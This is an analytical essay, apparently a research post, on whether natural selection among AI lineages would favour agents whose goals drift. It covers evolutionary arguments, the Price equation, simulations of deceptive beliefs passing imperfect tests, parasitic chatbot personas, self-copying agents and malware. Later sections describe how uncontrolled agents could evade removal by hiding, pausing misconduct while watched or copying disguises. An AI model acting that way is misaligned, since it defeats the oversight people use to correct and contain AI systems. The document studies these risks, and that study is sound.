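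*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* replies that pursuing power "for now" explains how an AI that wants paper clips could behave as if it valued knowledge, but not whether its motives would survive competition with rivals through repeated redesign. The AI would have to keep the idea of a paper clip meaningful as its understanding of physics changed, and a rival that valued intelligence for its own sake could avoid that work.

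Working out a definition takes some effort, but probably not much. A lineage can do it once and give the result to every copy, so the effort shrinks relative to the lineage's resources as it grows. An agent that values intelligence also has to decide what counts as intelligence as its ideas change. The post concedes that an AI with a narrow goal might need to win only once, if it could then prevent anyone else from competing.

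### Goals that cannot wait

Carlsmith thinks the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways, and lists several. The agent that wants leisure in a million years is a useful test case because it doesn't have the most obvious handicap.

Locusts are a problem for the leisure agent because matching them by burning everything would leave nothing for its leisure. It could not negotiate a slower race, either. Two agents that both want to use the galaxies later would gain from such a deal, but locusts want the burning itself. How much this matters depends on how much speed the extra burning adds. Carl Shulman's *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012) imagines locusts racing against a civilisation that wants to fill the stars with happy lives, and argues that the two would be almost equally competitive, since the civilisation can also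 expand at close to top speed. If burning 1% of each star system is enough to reach 99% of the locusts' speed, the leisure agent's frontier encloses 97% of the volume that theirs would in the same time, and the agent keeps nearly everything inside it.

This favours the leisure agent only if locusts can't easily take what it has settled. Carlsmith doubts that anyone can be confident about this. A commenter on the talk thinks defence is about 80% likely to have the advantage in space, and estimates that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value on average.

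Rules of conduct are a clearer handicap. Suppose the leisure agent also refuses to lie to customers, and lying would raise its growth from 20% to 21% a year. It can't postpone honesty for a million years, because the rule is about what it does now. If customers don't find out, a rival that lies would be 2.3 times as large as the honest agent after a century. Similarly, the fastest way to grow might require billions of overworked copies. An agent that cares about leisure at all times would count that as a serious loss, but one that cares only about leisure in the distant future would not.

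Some goals require an agent to protect something vulnerable. If the leisure is for the agent's human makers, the agent has to keep them and their descendants safe until the leisure begins. If the cost of protection is fixed and the agent's income grows 20% a year, protection that takes 1% of that income today will take less than 0.1% after 13 years. But a rival that can threaten those people has leverage over the agent, however large the agent grows.

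Caution can also put an agent behind. An agent that stops growing for ten years to think about whether it really wants leisure falls behind by a factor of about 6. The leisure agent can do most of this thinking later, since it has a million years. But it can't postpone a decision if its early choices are irreversible, for example if it has to build safeguards into the first probes it sends out. Carlsmith also suggests that it may be easier to persuade people of some goals than others. Customers might rather fund an agent that promises them something now than one that is saving for its own leisure.

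Some goals can't be made fully competitive by any change of tactics, and premise 5 is right to that extent. Most of these goals concern what happens now or on the way to the final goal. Carlsmith admits that it is "a little cheat-sy" to choose the most awkward rival from all possible value systems, since competition may never produce that rival. Competitiveness also depends on the environment: in Carlsmith's example, a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

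### Selection among goals and selection for drift

Some goals can beat others even if changing goals gives no advantage. Suppose a hundred lineages start at the same size and copy their goals exactly. Ninety-nine of them refuse to lie and grow by 20% a year, and one is willing to lie and grows by 21%. The dishonest lineage makes up half the total after about 550 years. Selection has changed which goals are common, even though every lineage, including the winner, has kept its original goals.

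Drift helps only if no lineage starts with the winning goals. A variable lineage might then find them first, as a mutator finds resistance to an antibiotic. To benefit for long, it also has to keep them. The gain from the new goals has to outweigh the losses, just as it must for a line that loses offspring to failed redesigns. In the example of lying, where growth rises from 20% to 21%, agents with the new goals gain on their rivals only if fewer than about 1 in 120 lose those goals each year. If 5% lose them, these agents become rarer relative to rivals, even though their goals are the best available.

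Any branch that stops drifting after it finds the better goals will outgrow the rest of its lineage. A commenter on *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* similarly argues that if an AI doesn't guard against drift, its values will drift until they make it do so, and will then stay fixed. Another commenter replies that if survival requires constant adaptation, an AI with precise, fixed values may not survive.

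That reply works only if the most competitive goals keep changing, not just the most competitive tactics. Suppose regulators fine liars heavily for a decade, ignore them for the next, and then fine them again. A lineage that adapted by changing its goals would have to learn to value honesty, lose that value and learn it again. An agent that cares only about growth would keep the same goal and lie only when there were no fines. The more often conditions change, the greater its advantage over a lineage that has to wait for the right change in values.

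The usual examples of goals that win therefore suggest that competition favours agents that preserve their goals, though not agents that people would want. Locusts have a strong reason to guard their goals, because a successor that spent time on music would grow more slowly. The pencil falls over once and then stays down. In both cases competition favours one particular goal, so the agents that acquire it and keep it do best.

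Carlsmith also describes how agents can gradually come to value useful things for their own sake, as someone saving for a house may end up just wanting money. If this happened in many AI lineages, their goals would drift towards growth, and selection might favour the lineages that drifted furthest. But a patient planner gains little from such a change while it is still accumulating resources, since it already behaves as if it wanted only growth.

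### If competition never ends

The patient agent eventually has to spend what it has saved. If it starts spending a fifth of its income on leisure while others are still competing, it takes on the same handicap the impatient agent had at the start. Waiting removes the handicap only if competition has ended by then or if nobody can take what the agent already has.

Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Farming is the historical example. It fed more people per area of land than hunting and gathering, and over thousands of years farming societies forced foragers to move away, die or take up farming, even though early farmers had worse nutrition and more disease. A world government, strong coordination between the main powers or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent such a future. AI with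 stable goals could also help prevent it.

If agents can build successors that share their goals exactly, the initial mix of goals largely determines the later mix, although agents whose goals can't wait are at a disadvantage. Otherwise, competition will continue to affect which goals survive, and an agent that is indifferent to its successors' goals will have an advantage because it can expand without checking them. Carlsmith lists this indifference among the ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail, and of all the exceptions it comes closest to favouring variable agents.

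Distance could make the advantage large. Millidge considers an AI that sends probes to other stars. Even Alpha Centauri is several light-years away, so a probe must make most decisions itself, and one in a distant galaxy might exchange only a few messages with its maker in billions of years. An AI that expected its probes to develop different goals might not send them that far. If it stopped at half the distance covered by a rival that didn't care about such changes, it would hold only an eighth of the volume. Error correction and stored copies of the original goals would reduce the risk and let an AI that wants to preserve its goals go further, but Millidge expects the limits of alignment to determine how large a region with shared values can be.

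Even then, a lineage can outgrow its rivals while few of its members keep its founder's goals. Suppose a careful lineage checks every successor, which slows its growth by 2% a year but keeps its goals unchanged. A careless lineage checks none, and 3% of its members change goals each year, without any effect on their growth. After 100 years, the careless lineage is about 7.5 times as large as the careful one. But fewer than 5% of its members still have the founder's goals. That is about a third as many members as the careful lineage has, so checking would have served the founder's goals better.

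## Who decides which AIs are copied, and where mutator conditions still hold

Even if AI lineages vary and undergo selection (premise 1), that selection could work against variable agents, because the people who choose which AI models to copy can reject any whose goals have changed.

### Hendrycks's three conditions

Hendrycks uses a test from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Natural selection acts on any population whose members differ (variation), resemble earlier members (retention) and spread at different rates (differential fitness).

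Hendrycks argues that AI agents will differ because users want them for different jobs and will give them different goals and limits. Later agents can easily retain traits of earlier ones, because a developer can copy an old model, modify it, imitate its behaviour or reuse its design and training data. Agents will spread at different rates because people will adopt the ones they find useful, including some that only appear useful, and keep some that are awkward to switch off.

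Hendrycks supports the test with the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. If z is an agent's value for the trait and w is the number of copies it leaves, then

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w · Δz) / w̄,

where w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is how far an agent's copies differ from it on average. The first term measures selection and the second measures change during copying.

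Suppose half of all agents are honest (z = 1) and half are not (z = 0). Each honest agent leaves 1 copy and each dishonest agent leaves 1.1. Selection then lowers the honest share by 2.4 percentage points in one generation. This is the first term, which Premise 1 concerns. If 5% of the honest agents' copies also turn out dishonest, this value drift lowers the share by another 2.4 points, which is the second term.

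Hendrycks expects selection to favour agents with weak limits, because an agent allowed to break the law when it won't get caught has more options than one that is never allowed to. In one passage, he comes close to the mutator argument. He speculates that if AIs design their own successors, the systems least constrained by their programmers would improve fastest and drift furthest from their intended nature. But the lack of constraint causes both, and the drift itself doesn't help. A developer who gave an agent more freedom in its methods while still checking its goals might get much of the faster improvement without the drift.

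### The domestication reply

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions but consider those conditions minimal. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. These include how accurately individuals reproduce, how smoothly fitness changes as traits change, and whether success depends on an individual's own features or on accident. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because their copies do not vary, although some viruses spread more than others.

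Lewontin's conditions and the Price equation apply regardless of who or what does the selecting, so both cover a dog breeder who lets only gentle dogs have puppies. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks starts from this broad sense of natural selection but reaches conclusions that hold only for blind selection, which does tend to produce selfish creatures. They compare present AI to domesticated animals, whose owners control their reproduction. For example, GPT-5 exists because OpenAI decided to build it, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and left varied copies of itself.

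A domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, since an army could breed one to kill. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that AIs could become a grave danger if they "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision.

Breeding matters for mutators because a breeder can select directly on the tendency to vary. In bacteria, selection acts on a broken repair gene almost entirely through the mutations that come with it. A farmer who notices that one plant's seeds keep producing different crops can keep the best crop and throw the unstable plant away. Similarly, an AI developer can keep the best successor of a model and discard the model if its successors keep changing their goals.

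### The 2026 exchange in PNAS

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry made a similar distinction in an April 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to the abstract reproduced by The Living Library, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction in "breeder" scenarios, while in "ecosystem" scenarios selection arises from an open environment. Boudry reports that their example of breeding is genetic algorithms, in which programmers score and breed candidate solutions. Their example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulation in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time, and in which parasites evolved.

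They disagree mainly over where today's AI belongs. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that the domestication argument assumes central control. When anyone can download and modify a model, many users, hobbyists and competitors do the selecting, which in their view looks more like ecology than animal husbandry. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still domestication. Thousands of medieval farmers developed crop varieties without a central plan, and different breeders took dogs in many directions. Boudry thinks a mix of selectors makes it less likely that all AIs will converge on one selfish type.

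This answers the claim that selection has become blind, but many breeders are also harder to coordinate. If 999 developers reject a version with changed goals and one adopts it, the version survives, and its spread then depends on how many people want to use it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make the related point that a company might select for docility, after which platforms select for engagement or for evading filters, and adversaries select for offensive capability. Boudry compares the result to cigarettes, which companies designed to be addictive, since the harm is real but comes from what people want.

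A third dispute is about what breeders can observe. In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), a response to Boudry's commentary, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to rule out. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that all breeders worked this way until recently, and that they shaped dogs for millennia without knowing any genetics.

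The precedent is less comforting for AI because a faulty AI can have many copies, while a dog with a hidden bad temper is a single animal. Suppose a fault appears in one job in 100,000. A test of 30,000 jobs has about a 74% chance of missing it, and if customers then run ten million jobs a day, the fault appears about 100 times a day. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention that new potato varieties often turned out poisonous because breeding had reactivated a dormant gene.

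The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues expect it to give AI systems leverage over people, whether it evolves or emerges from training. Boudry argues that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because deception doesn't affect its future spread. This seems too strong. If an agent convinces customers that unfinished work is finished, and its developer builds the next version from the model that customers liked best, deception affects which model leaves descendants. Boudry argues more convincingly that deception reduces a model's fitness when developers catch it, because they retrain models that deceive.

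### What each side would expect for goals

Neither side discusses mutators' advantage over accurate strains as a forecast for AI, but their positions have different implications for it.

If Boudry and Friederich are right, goals will vary between lineages but stay fairly stable within each one. A law firm and a games company want different things from an agent, just as shepherds and hunters want different dogs, but neither customer wants its agent to change without warning. A lineage whose goals drifted would lose customers, and its developers would discontinue it.

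The other side would expect goals to change in ways breeders don't observe. Selection for ability might weaken human control, and changes in goals that don't affect visible behaviour would accumulate by accident. Outside human control, goals that help an agent spread would replace other goals. This would select for particular goals rather than for a tendency to keep changing them.

### Do buyers and regulators reward fidelity?

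The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1984 that selection among organisations generally favours stability. Customers, investors and courts prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they did. To do both, an organisation has to reproduce its structure from day to day, and the routines that allow this also make it hard to change. Organisations that resist change therefore tend to survive, even if nobody set out to make them rigid. Hannan and Freeman thought the most dangerous changes were to an organisation's core, which included its stated goals, form of authority, core technology and marketing strategy.

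They expected a change in the core to make an old organisation as vulnerable as a new one. Suppose 10% of new organisations fail in their first year, and the rate falls by one percentage point a year until it settles at 2%. A long-established organisation has an 82% chance of surviving another ten years if it stays as it is, and 56% if it changes its core and its failure rate returns to that of a new organisation. The change is worthwhile only if the yearly failure rate from staying the same has risen above about 5.6%.

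Later tests gave mixed results. Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett (1993) studied about a thousand Finnish newspapers over nearly two centuries and found that major changes raised the risk of failure, but that this added risk declined with time. A 1991 study of American airlines by Kelly and Amburgey did not find that core changes made failure more likely. Jitendra Singh, Robert House and David Tucker (1986) found that some changes were harmful and others helpful among voluntary organisations in Toronto. Any link between change and failure may also arise partly because organisations in trouble have more reason to change.

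The theory only partly supports the idea that competition favors faithful agents. It predicts a penalty for changing core technology as well as goals, yet AI developers replace their core technology every few months without losing their customers. Buyers of AI seem to tolerate large changes in ability if the product still does what they bought it for.

Aviation shows that competition can reward safety. Boudry and Friederich note that airlines compete on their safety records, and that security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, under strict regulation. But a change in an AI agent's goals, unlike a plane crash, may go unnoticed by customers. Hendrycks points out that AI buyers have already accepted less predictable systems in return for greater ability. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion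 in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect, but such programs were replaced by deep learning systems that don't follow rules of this kind.

Regulators could make unplanned variation more burdensome. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to PNAS, propose that developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records covering prompts, memories, adapters and merged models, and that every variant have a signature the developer can revoke. Under such rules, a lineage that changed in one tested step each year would require much less documentation than one that changed every day. Predictability is still only a rough substitute for fidelity, because many buyers would be satisfied with an agent that predictably flatters its users, or with one whose changed goal never showed in its work.

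### What mutation does when a test selects

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, modelled selection by an imperfect test. Each simulated AI holds a set of beliefs. Every belief has a signal, which is how well it scores on the test, and a true value, which is how much good it does in the world. A belief is deceptive if its signal is positive and its true value negative. If signal and value follow normal distributions centred on zero with correlation ρ, the share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

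1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π.

This is 25% for a test that is unrelated to true value, about 10% at ρ = 0.8 and zero for a perfect test.

An AI's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to e^(βF), where F is its test score and β is the strength of selection. At β = 15, an AI that scores 0.1 higher than another is about 4.5 times as likely to become a parent.

In the first runs, where offspring were exact copies, the quality of the test mattered most. With a test unrelated to true value, 35% of beliefs ended up deceptive, and with a perfect test none did. Stronger selection mainly brought the result sooner. Exact copying can't create better beliefs, so the population settles on a combination that was there at the start, good or bad.

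Eicher then drew beliefs from three clusters: benign, neutral and deceptive. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of beliefs, 32% of the final population's beliefs were deceptive. Part of that rise may come from how deceptive beliefs were counted, because some beliefs from the neutral cluster also have a positive signal and a negative value.

Mutation, which swapped some of an offspring's beliefs for others from the pool, made selection much more effective at raising scores. At β = 15, the average score rose from 0.70 to 0.96, while the average true value stayed slightly below zero. When the same questions activated similar beliefs, a belief with a poor signal could also hitchhike, spreading alongside one with a good signal.

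Further runs also changed the test. Making the test's makers better at detecting true value reduced deception but also lowered the AIs' scores, which Eicher reads as an economic loss. Updating the questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value when it was the only change. When Eicher combined both changes with mutation, the deceptive share fell by 8.7 percentage points from the baseline, true value rose, and scores stayed about the same.

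So mutation can help deceptive beliefs take over under a poor test and help remove them under a good one. Eicher did not try mutation with each improvement separately, so how much mutation itself contributed to the best result is uncertain. The simulation supports the claim that variation within a population gives selection more differences to act on. But it never set mutating AIs against exact copies, so it doesn't test whether variable agents would displace them.

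### Three cases closer to bacteria

Rana and Singh suggest checking five properties to tell whether an AI system contains a working evolutionary loop. These are whether it can start new copies of itself, whether changes persist in those copies, what produces variation, what selects among variants, and what access the system has to its surroundings. Three kinds of software come closer to having all five than a company's product does.

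**Agents outside human control.** Müller and colleagues cite reports that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instruction. *Personality Self-Replicators* considers agents that consist of a few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, which describe a personality and its aims. The agents run on a separate language model. Any edit to the files is then a mutation, even a single line that the agent adds to its own history.

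Such a file could contain something close to a broken repair gene: an instruction to rewrite itself freely. Anyone who copies the whole file copies the instruction along with any improvements it has led to. But these agents can split and combine freely, so another agent could take a useful paragraph and leave the instruction behind. They can also plan their edits. And the language model shapes much of their conduct, which their edits to the file don't change. A commenter on Boudry's essay makes a similar point about feral dogs, which still wag their tails because people bred their ancestors.

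A persona is a character that a language model adopts in conversation. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* describes personas that appear in one chatbot and continue in others, sometimes because the chatbot guides the user to another provider. Most of the cases Lopez found began with ChatGPT 4o. Users post texts that lead other people's chatbots to adopt the same persona, and they can edit the texts before passing them on.

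*Persona Parasitology* argues that the pattern of text replicates and the persona is more like a symptom. A persona may sincerely want to help its user while the text that produces it spreads by harming people, so the persona's goals are a poor guide to what selection favours. The essay also lists differences from biology: the texts mix freely, the models can adapt them deliberately, and companies replace the models every few months.

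Those replacements leave little time for selection. If a text passes to new users about once a week and one version has a 10% advantage, that version becomes about twelve times more common relative to its rivals in six months. A version that started at one in a million would still be very rare when the next model arrived. The essay predicted distinct strains for different routes of transmission, such as long private relationships and public forums. It proposed checking in late 2026, and said that if the phenomenon was still uniform then, this would count against strong selection.

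**Malware that alters its own code.** Boudry calls computer viruses the closest analogue to feral AI. They have spread in the wild since the 1980s, and some change their own code to avoid detection. Neither attackers nor defenders have gained a lasting advantage. *Personality Self-Replicators* mentions Emotet, a malicious program that police from eight countries shut down in 2021 and that was spreading again within a year.

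Self-altering computer viruses usually change how their code looks but not what it does. Random changes to the working instructions would mostly produce broken copies. These viruses resemble bacteria whose surface genes mutate quickly while the rest of the genome is copied accurately. In the terms used for AI agents, such viruses are faithful because they keep their purpose.

The table applies the six conditions for mutator success in bacteria to these cases. The entries are judgements, since nobody has measured most of these quantities.

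| Condition | Uncontrolled agents | Spreading personas | Self-altering malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful variants are scarce | Sometimes, against new defences | Probably not | Yes for new methods, no for new disguises |
| Linkage is tight | Partly, if agents copy whole files | No, users mix texts freely | Yes, each copy carries the whole program |
| Variation is blind and general | Partly, some edits are planned | Partly, people edit on purpose | Blind, but mostly limited to the disguise |
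| No faster way to adapt | No, agents can learn and borrow | No, models and users can redesign the text | Mostly for the program, but its authors can update it |
| Variable type is common enough | Unknown | Unknown | Possible in a large outbreak |
| Population is poorly adapted | Yes, at first | Yes, after each new model | Yes, after each new defence |

None of the three meets every condition. Malware comes closest in how it copies itself, but it doesn't vary its goals. Text-file agents can vary their goals, but they can also learn, plan and borrow.

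### When defenders act like an antibiotic

Trying to remove uncontrolled agents could bring them closer to the bacterial case. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that any imperfect control selects most strongly for escape from that control, as antibiotics select for resistance, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

In a hypothetical case, two lineages each have a million simple agents, and defenders remove 99% of the agents they recognise in every round. A lineage with no hidden agents shrinks to about one agent after three rounds. In the faithful lineage, each agent has a one in ten million chance of carrying a change that hides it, so the lineage has only about a 10% chance of containing a hidden agent when the removals begin. In the variable lineage, the chance per agent is one in 100,000, so the lineage contains ten hidden agents on average and almost certainly survives.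 Mutators have the same advantage when someone adds an antibiotic to a culture.

Usually an agent would escape detection because its tactics had changed. But if defenders recognise agents by their goals, for example by looking for agents that run scams, an agent whose goal has drifted to something else escapes. Once defenders learn to recognise the new goal too, another change helps. Because the best goal keeps changing, a lineage that continues to change its goals could outlast one whose goals stay the same.

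An agent that understands why others are disappearing does not need this variation. It can stop running scams while defenders are watching and resume later, without changing its goal. It can also copy the disguise of an agent that survived. Variable agents therefore have an advantage only if they are numerous, poor at planning and unable to learn from one another. Boudry expects defenders to have capable, domesticated AIs to hunt such agents, which would make the removals more thorough. But unless defenders remove every agent, they also strengthen selection for agents they fail to recognise.
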